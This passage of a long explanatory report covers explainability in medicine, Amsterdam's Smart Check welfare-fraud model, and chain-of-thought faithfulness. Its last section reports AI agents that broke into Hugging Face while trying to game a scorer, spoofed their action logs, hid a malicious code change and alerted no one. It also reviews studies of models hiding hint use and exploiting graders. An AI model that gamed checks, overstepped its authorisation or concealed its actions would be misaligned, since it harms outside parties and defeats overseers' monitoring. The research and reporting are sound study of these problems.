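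Participants said they had used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other information. In earlier studies that provided links to outside pages, at most 28% of people clicked on them. Warren and colleagues think putting the documents on the same screen accounts for part of the difference. Sessions took about 30 minutes, with a limit of five minutes per claim. Clinicians and security analysts may have less time, and their documents are usually longer.

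*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust and reliance in the same data. That figure is doubtful because the correlations within the three groups are all negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups used the AI's answers about equally often, so differences between them are unlikely to explain why the overall correlation is positive.

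In the Michigan cases, the evidence shown might be that a patient has no fever and a normal white blood cell count, which both make pneumonia less likely. A clinician can check these facts in seconds. However, as with the evidence that security analysts prefer, the model may not have used them.

### Whether validation should come before explanation

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that saliency maps and similar methods cannot justify an individual decision about a patient. A doctor may trust a wrong prediction more if the explanation looks sensible, and if it looks strange, she cannot tell whether the prediction or the explanation is wrong. They think hospitals should rely on thorough validation, measuring a model's accuracy on patients it has not seen, including patients from other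 hospitals. They compare this with drugs such as paracetamol, which doctors prescribe because trials show that it works, although nobody fully understands how.

They still accept that developers can use explanations to look for faults in a model as a whole. Their critics give this use more weight. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of recorded variables. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. The model could be very accurate in that hospital but fail in one where priests visit every patient. Clinicians are well placed to notice this problem because they know why priests visit patients.

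The same article cites models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Validation revealed a problem, as the models did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Explanations helped researchers identify what was wrong. Using saliency maps and other methods, they found that the models relied on features unrelated to the disease, such as text markers on the images.

Validation can also miss errors. Jenna Wiens, who helped lead the 2023 experiment, gives the example of data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on these data may learn that women are at lower risk. If the test data contain the same missed diagnoses, the model will look accurate because it repeats the doctors' mistake. Testing on data from more hospitals will not help if doctors there also underdiagnose women. The remedy is to establish the correct diagnoses independently and report accuracy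 separately for women and men. An X-ray saliency map would be of little use because it would at most show that the model relies on some part of the chest.

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reviews arguments that clinicians may treat AI as an authority and feel obliged to follow it, particularly under time pressure. Some worry that certifying a model as highly accurate could strengthen this tendency. Explanations have not been shown to weaken it, so this concern is mainly a reason to test clinicians and the model together, including on cases the model gets wrong.

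For decisions about individual patients, the evidence favours Ghassemi and her colleagues. The clinicians in the 2023 experiment received maps meant to make the bias obvious, but their accuracy still fell by about nine percentage points. Validation by age group would have exposed the pneumonia bias before any clinician saw the model.

### What medical regulators ask for

Under US law, explanations can affect whether software is regulated as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that advises health professionals if, among other conditions, the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but the condition is in the statute and still applies. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical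 images, so a model like the one in Michigan would count as a device whatever explanations it provided.

Malcom and Smith note that the FDA has called for the logic of AI models to be transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. The 2023 results cast doubt on whether clinicians who can review a model's reasoning will notice when it is wrong.

In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles on transparency for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies recommend that manufacturers design information around the people who will use it, and that they communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A manufacturer can therefore follow the principles without providing a saliency map, but will find it much harder without performance data.

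In the EU, Article 86 of the AI Act gives few patients a right to have a diagnosis explained, because Annex III covers emergency triage but not diagnostic software in general. The GDPR right will rarely help either, because a doctor normally makes the final decision. Most patients will have to ask the doctor, who may know only the model's score and which area of the X-ray was highlighted.

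## Welfare fraud in Amsterdam: a model simple enough to read

A saliency map leaves a doctor guessing what the model responded to in the highlighted part of an X-ray. Amsterdam tried to avoid such guesswork with Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city chose a type of model whose whole calculation a person can read. It also shared several versions of the model and figures on its results with Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, which published their investigation in 2025.

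### Why the city wanted a readable model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may request bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025, republished from MIT Technology Review). The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to replace the caseworker's first check. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of investigations. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

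The city also wanted to avoid repeating earlier failures. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. It resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file and any earlier applications for benefits. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background indirectly. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, they originally included year of birth but removed it after objections from the Participation Council, a panel of benefit recipients and their advocates.

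The model gave each application a risk score, and applications scoring above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, states that the model made clear which data had led to each label. One enforcement employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and someone in another department made the final decision.

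### How an explainable boosting machine calculates a score

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a method that grew out of work by Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and colleagues in 2012 and 2013. An EBM learns one curve for each input, which gives the number of points that each possible value adds or subtracts. It also learns a few tables for pairs of inputs. The score is the sum of these points:

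$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{(i,j)\in K}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here p is the risk score, β₀ is a starting value, fᵢ is the curve for input *i*, and K is the small set of pairs that the model uses. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, so the points can add up to any number while p stays between 0 and 1.

The training program builds the curves gradually, starting with a very small decision tree that uses only the first input and moves the scores slightly closer to the correct labels. The next tree uses only the second input and corrects part of the remaining error. The program cycles through all the inputs thousands of times, then adds up each input's trees to form that input's curve. Finally, it looks for the pairs of inputs that would remove most of the remaining error. Fifteen inputs form 105 pairs, so the model stays readable only if the developers keep a few.

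The following example is invented and has only three inputs. An applicant has three addresses on file, assets of €4,000 and no earlier benefits.

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −0.40 |
| Three addresses | +0.50 |
| Assets of €4,000 | +0.20 |
| No earlier benefits | +0.10 |
| Three addresses combined with assets of €4,000 | +0.15 |
| Total | +0.55 |

A total of 0.55 gives a score of 1/(1 + e^−0.55) = 0.63, so the model flags her application. If two addresses are worth 0 points and the pair then adds nothing, an otherwise identical applicant with two addresses would have a total of −0.10. His score would be 0.48, and the model would not flag him.

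Unlike a LIME or SHAP explanation, an EBM's list of points consists of the numbers the model added up, so it is faithful by construction. When two inputs have a combined effect, the list shows it on a separate line instead of splitting it between them. The points are still measured against a baseline, because each curve is normally centred on the average for the training data, but the baseline is the same for every applicant.

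However, the table does not show why three addresses are worth half a point. People who move often may make more mistakes in their applications, but the curve would look the same if past investigators had checked them more closely and therefore found more mistakes.

### How the city measured and corrected bias

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators reviewed the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first version:

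| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be investigated needlessly. By the third measure, Dutch applicants fared worse, because a larger share of the model's flags against them were wrong.

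The second row is the first row multiplied by the third. For non-Dutch applicants, 53.04% × 33.33% = 17.68%. As long as the model flags one group more often than another, the city cannot make the groups equal in both the second and third rows. Lighthouse Reports overstates the conflict by calling it mathematically guaranteed that reducing one kind of bias will increase another when the true rates differ between groups. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once.

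Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. To correct this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose investigators had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating. The developers could make the labelled cases in each group count as 50 by giving each of the 60 a weight of 0.83 and each of the 40 a weight of 1.25. Among applicants whose applications had been in order, they would raise the weight of non-Western applicants and lower that of Western ones. Nationality would then no longer predict the label, so inputs that stand in for nationality would lose some of their influence.

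In tests, the new weights removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. They also widened the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that treating migrants equally as a whole would not rule out discrimination against subgroups such as migrant women.

Changing the weights also changes the curves, so the same application could have received different points before and after the correction. Each list of points would have accurately shown how that version of the model scored the application. The city found the bias by comparing results across groups, which does not require a readable model.

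### What the live pilot found

The city then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot mostly led to more investigations, and flagged applications were hardly more likely to merit one than under the old process. The bias also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The city had earlier found the same biases in its caseworkers.

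The city's own summary, on Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers judged the same applications in parallel with the model. If the model replaced them completely, as Lighthouse Reports writes, the city's claim of better performance rests on comparing the model and caseworkers on different applications.

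The finding that bias was inconclusive is easier to defend. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, about 22% more. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least this large about 15% of the time. If there were twice as many wrong flags in each group, it would do so much less often. A pilot of this size could therefore raise a serious suspicion of bias without showing whether the model was biased.

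Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in the ordinary process. Suppose a score of 0.56 was an accurate probability in training data where half the cases merited investigation. The score then corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44 = 1.27. If only 7% of new applicants merit investigation, the same evidence gives odds of 1.27 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096, or a probability of about 9%. In that case, an official could see exactly how the model calculated 0.56 and still not know that the probability was about 9%.

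The project team wanted another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. In its Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, the city lists the model as out of use but still states that it can select applications better than a staff member.

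### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Amsterdam chose the kind of model that Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, recommends in her influential paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She objects to the common practice of training a model that nobody can read and then adding a post-hoc explanation.

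Her main point is that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful to the model. If it matched the model in every case, the original model would be unnecessary. If it matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person affected usually can't tell whether theirs is one of them. She also argues that a black box makes errors in the input data harder to find. An official who enters the wrong number of past offences may never notice the effect on a score that combines more than a hundred factors.

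Rudin argues that organisations generally don't have to accept these problems to get accurate predictions. Many different models often predict about equally well, and if there are enough of them, one is likely to be simple. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A model with three if-then rules, based only on age, sex and previous offences, was about as accurate.

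She proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require developers who sell a black box to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. This would give a buyer such as a city council a figure to discuss, which is useful because the accuracy gap depends heavily on the kind of data.

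### Whether readability costs accuracy

For tables of data like Amsterdam's, the gap in accuracy between readable models and others is usually small. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) compared models that predict which pneumonia patients will die. A forerunner of the EBM had a 0.857 probability of ranking a patient who died as higher-risk than one who survived, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer et al., 2025) compared seven models of the EBM's general type with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

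Newer models may reopen the gap in accuracy. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues introduced a version of TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025). On datasets of up to 10,000 cases, a range that includes Amsterdam's 3,400, it clearly outperformed collections of decision trees that had been tuned for hours. But a better model would only have reproduced the city's questionable labels more accurately.

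For images, a curve for each pixel would be meaningless. In *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), Rudin and colleagues instead developed a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, and shows the viewer the matches. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the corresponding ordinary network. However, a part of the network that nobody can read still determines what counts as similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that changes a viewer can barely see, such as traces of image compression, could alter the matches in ways that made no sense to people.

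The gap is larger for text. On a standard test of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, simple classifiers that count words and pairs of words reached about 83% accuracy, while the language model BERT reached 94.9% in 2018. Word counts miss much of what a sentence means, including the effect of a "not" several words earlier. Rudin's argument therefore applies well to a decision based on 15 recorded facts, but much less well when a security team has to classify emails.

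### Whether people notice a readable model's mistakes

Readability helps developers most when they know enough about the subject to recognise a strange curve. In the pneumonia data, asthma appeared to lower a patient's risk of death because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment improved their chances. Doctors knew that the pattern was wrong as medical advice, and Caruana and colleagues could see the problem in the model and correct it. Welfare officials have no comparable knowledge of how many points three addresses should be worth.

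Even specialists can miss such problems. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted faults in data and gave data scientists either SHAP charts or curves from the same type of model as the EBM. Many trusted these displays too readily, and few could accurately describe what the displays showed.

People who use a model for individual decisions may do worse when they can read it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each feature by a weight and added up the results. The model used either two or eight features, and some participants saw the weights while others saw only the predicted price.

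Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting what it would do. But they did not follow it more closely when its predictions were good. A few apartments were unusual, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced them far too high. Participants who saw the weights were less likely to correct these mistakes than those who saw only the price. The researchers suspect that the extra information distracted them from the odd apartment. When a note described what was unusual about an apartment, participants moved further from the model's price.

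These participants were not professionals, and an apartment price is easier to judge than an incomplete welfare application. Still, the employees who checked Smart Check's flags had a similar task, with 15 inputs to consider. The published results don't compare employees who saw the model's points with employees who saw only its label, so there is no evidence that seeing the points helped employees reject wrong flags. A warning that an application was unlike anything in the training data might have been more useful.

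### Labels, fairness and justification

Every fairness measure the city used depends on someone's judgement of which applications merited investigation. The results for the first version imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones were judged to merit it. The difference could come from the applications or from stricter treatment of non-Dutch applicants, and the city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation. If stricter treatment had led investigators to confirm 5 wrong flags in every 100 non-Dutch applicants, the true share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged would be 22.7% instead of 17.7%, but the curves and the table of results would stay the same.

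The Participation Council objected to any use of the model, arguing in March 2022 that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that processing every applicant's data to find them was disproportionate. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Making the model more readable would not address either objection. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, a case study of a black-box fraud model in a major Dutch city, makes the related point that explanation methods rarely take account of the institutions in which a model operates.

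Disclosure did make these arguments possible. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI (System Risk Indication), a national system that combined data from many government agencies to identify people who might be committing welfare, tax or labour fraud. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour. Authorities make the same argument about passenger screening. Because of this secrecy, the court could not check how the system worked or whether its safeguards against discrimination were adequate. It found that the law behind SyRI was not transparent and verifiable enough, and that it violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

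The secrecy around SyRI left open whether it discriminated. In Amsterdam, journalists could examine the model, and they found that it disadvantaged parents, which the city had missed. To find this, they also needed to test the model on individual records. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing those records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals for each group. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

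After the pilot, the city went back to relying on caseworkers. Its own analysis had found that their decisions were biased against women and Dutch nationals. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council drafted in 2024, announces a trial that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Unlike records of past investigations, random checks would show how often errors occur among people whom nobody suspected.

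## Language-model agents: whether written reasoning shows why they acted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running commands on a computer. Nobody can read a language model's calculation the way an Amsterdam official could read Smart Check's points. But these agents wrote out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, as they worked, and investigators used it to find out why the agents had attacked a company that had no part in their task.

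OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 security exercises. In each one, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another and the internet. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal software store, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day in August.

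### What the agents wrote

Many of the agents had an unsolvable exercise, because the flaw they were supposed to use gave no access to the flag. Within hours, agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could calculate the flag without exploiting anything. They didn't submit it. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and wrote that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. They spent the next days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate, and hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face.

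OpenAI had not used such a check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flag and passed. Without the written reasoning, investigators would have seen only that the agents had the right answer, withheld it and broke into another company. The reasoning showed that the agents did this because they wrongly expected the scorer to include the check. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* points out that the mistake was understandable, since the public code for ExploitGym does include it.

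The agents also wrote that the attack went beyond their instructions. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server", and another decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. METR found no agent that believed the attack was part of the exercise, but it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. At least one agent called the activity malicious and did not take part. A search of all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did so.

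### Two accounts of the motive

OpenAI's report says that the agents tried to cheat "by finding the solutions online". An early Fortune article (2026) had also described the models as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. But METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. To study their motives, METR had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and label every reason the agents gave.

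| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Since 97 and 89 of the 100 agents gave the first two reasons, at least 86 must have given both. The accounts therefore include the same motives but differ in which mattered more. When the language model had to pick one main motive for each agent, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

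This ranking is the weakest part of the finding. METR did not have time to inspect the labels carefully, and it notes that the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, an agent might want the record of an earlier attempt because it contained a solution or because it showed how the scorer had judged that attempt. The ranking matters for prevention. If agents were after answers, developers can protect the answers better. If they were trying to satisfy a scorer that did not exist, removing unsolvable exercises and telling agents how scoring works would help more.

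### Records that supported the reasoning

To check whether the reasoning, actions and messages belonged together, METR drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. It found the exact action for 93 and identified the likely agent for another six. This confirms that the agents did what the transcripts describe, but not that they acted for the reasons they wrote.

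The exercises themselves provide better evidence about motive. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22%), but this group made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board. If agents had turned to the board regardless of which exercise they had, the share would have been close to 22%. The pattern supports the agents' own account, that they looked for other routes because their task was impossible, and it does not depend on what they wrote about their motives.

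Hugging Face's records confirmed who had carried out the attack. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after being broken into. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's software store.

The action logs were not always reliable, because agents had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. In one, an agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the agents described them openly in their reasoning.

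The agents showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR is not sure why, but suggests that the models may have learned to ignore the possibility that their reasoning would be scored, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. In this case, an investigator could use the reasoning to find false entries in the action log.

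The two reports seem to disagree about how far this tampering reached. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use, but METR found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received.

### What the investigators could not settle

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack as an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model behind the rest. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so METR could not run it to test a motive directly, for example by telling an agent that no scorer would read its transcript and seeing whether it still joined the attack.

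They also relied on AI for most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or word fragments). GPT-5.6 Sol, itself one of the models involved, searched them and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but cannot rule it out.

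This particularly weakens METR's conclusion that agents rarely wrote about deceiving people, which depends on GPT-5.6 Sol having noticed and reported any examples. METR also reports that agents often planned how to fool automated checks, and a person can read many examples of that.

OpenAI limited the investigation as well. It set the period covered, which excluded later break-ins to its own systems, and the agreed questions did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI studied that question itself and found that cheating and probing computer systems for unintended ways to finish a task had both become more common over the training runs that led to the research model. It measured this by reviewing past chains of thought, so these findings depend on the same kind of evidence.

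OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts of reasoning. Some LessWrong commenters argue that such an investigation is not independent, because METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. METR acknowledges that concern about future cooperation influenced its drafting, but it stands by its conclusions and says that any information important to them that OpenAI withheld is noted as withheld.

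### Why a chain of thought can be part of the computation

Unlike a post-hoc explanation, a chain of thought comes before the decision and can influence it. A language model produces one token at a time and computes each from all the text so far, including what it has just written. It can therefore write down an intermediate result and use it in a later step.

Suppose a model has to multiply 47 by 36. It writes that 47 × 30 = 1,410 and 47 × 6 = 282, then answers 1,692. A tester can change 282 to 292 and let the model continue from there. If it now answers 1,702, it used the written step. If it still answers 1,692, it got the result another way and did not need the written steps.

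In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut models' written reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the answer changed. The models depended heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks, but in others they usually gave the same answer despite the changes.

A chain of thought can be unfaithful even though it comes before the answer. The model may have determined the answer internally before it wrote any reasoning, or the text may leave out something that affected the answer. Changing a written step can reveal that the answer was already determined, but finding an omission requires changing the question.

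### The hint test

Researchers look for omissions with a simple experiment:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the same question again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it mentions the hint's influence.

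Some models change their answers from one run to the next even without a hint, so switches that would have happened by chance must be subtracted from the count. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. With the hint, 40 answers switch to the hinted option and 10 switch to the other two options, about five each. Chance therefore accounts for about five of the 40 switches, and the hint caused the other 35 or so. If 14 chains of thought mention the hint, the acknowledgement rate is 14 out of 35, or 40%.

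Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), testing GPT-3.5 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude. In one version of the test, the right answer in every worked example was option A. The models then tended to choose A for the new question and to write an argument for it. Such hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, but only one of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer mentioned the hint.

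Those models lacked the long training in step-by-step reasoning that later became common. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two models that had it. When they used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint said that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it 41% of the time and R1 19%. Both models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions. Unfaithful chains of thought were also longer on average than faithful ones, so the omissions were not due to brevity.

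The same study trained models in six settings where they could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The models learned to exploit it in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

More recent models can score much higher. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young ran the hint test on 12 models with publicly available weights. They acknowledged hints at rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended on the type of hint, with models acknowledging the user's stated opinion in 53.9% of cases but an appeal to consistency in only 35.5%.

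These percentages partly depend on how researchers decide whether a text acknowledges a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three methods to the same chains of thought. A search for key phrases gave an overall rate of 74.4%, adding language-model judges to that search gave 82.6%, and a separate language model gave 69.7%. Some models also ranked differently depending on the method. A buyer therefore can't compare one supplier's 80% with another's 70% unless both used the same questions, hints and judge.

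Asking a model directly whether it used the hint is not a reliable check either. Walden (2026), in *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, found that models denied relying on a hint even when the instructions allowed them to use it and the experiment showed that they had.

### Leaving out a hint and hiding a plan

In the hint test, a model can adopt a professor's answer in a single step without writing anything down, so it does not need to mention the professor. The omission shows that the chain of thought is incomplete, but not that the model could work through a long plan without leaving any trace in the text.

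Zaman and Srivastava (2025) press this objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They found that many chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When models could write more, they mentioned the hint much more often, in up to 90% of cases in some settings. A hint that the text did not mention could still affect the answer by changing the written steps.

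*When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, used harder tasks that models could not complete without writing out intermediate steps. The reasoning then usually revealed what a model was doing. METR reached a similar result in August 2025 with hints that a model could use only by working through a complicated calculation. When a model used such a hint, its reasoning almost always showed that it had done the calculation.

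The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in this second position. Their plans lasted for days, involved hundreds of other agents, and depended on details that no model could keep track of without writing. This makes it credible that the transcripts show the main steps of the plans, such as how an agent would enter a server. It gives less support to the ranking of motives, because a preference for one goal over another can influence a model without appearing in the text.

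Later models will also likely be able to do more work without writing it out, so a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, and they can sometimes compare it with the model's own account of its reasoning. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic made this comparison for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a more readable approximation of the model from features, which are patterns of internal activity that each correspond to something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 6". They then traced how these features influenced one another to produce an answer.

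When the model added 36 and 59, two processes ran in parallel. One estimated the sum roughly. The other used only the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. If the rough estimate is between 88 and 97, the correct answer is 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, and it does give 95, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from texts written by people but developed its own way of adding during training. The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal this.

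That explanation came after the answer, but the study also contains an example with a chain of thought. The researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round the result down, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. The model could not calculate this cosine. It wrote that the value was about 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. The researchers traced the 0.8 inside the model back to the 4 in their question. The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer and then presented the steps in the usual order. The true cosine is about 0.76 (with the angle in radians), so the correct result is 3.

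### Checking by intervention

A traced pathway is only a hypothesis, because the readable approximation may differ from the real model. To test it, researchers change the activity inside the real model and see whether the output changes as predicted. For example, they could suppress the pattern for "6 plus 9" and activate the pattern for two digits whose sum ends in 3. If the traced pathway is right, the answer should change from 95 to 93. This is similar to testing feature attributions by replacing an input, but here researchers replace activity inside the model.

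*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) altered a model's internal activity to examine why it cheats. Anthropic's researchers identified patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion words, though they do not claim that the model feels anything. They gave it programming tasks that it could not solve legitimately, and the pattern for "desperate" grew stronger as its attempts failed. The model cheated more often when they artificially strengthened this pattern, and less often when they strengthened the pattern for "calm".

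In some cases the model cheated more while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Someone who read only that reasoning would have seen no sign of the influence, which the researchers knew about because they had created it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack also faced impossible tasks, but they ran on different models from a different company, so the study does not explain their behaviour.

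Interventions show that a pattern can cause a behaviour, but not that it caused a particular past decision. A very strong change to a pattern can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the pattern's meaning, so researchers need to compare it with equally strong changes to unrelated patterns. With the tracing method, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and even those results captured only part of the computation. An investigator can use these methods to test a specific doubt about an agent's stated reasons, but not yet to determine its actual reasons.

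### Whether reasoning will stay readable

Monitorability is how well a person or another model can tell what an AI system is doing by reading its reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model. That month, it also discussed keeping reasoning out of automated grading, in which software scores a model's work during training and reinforces whatever scores well.

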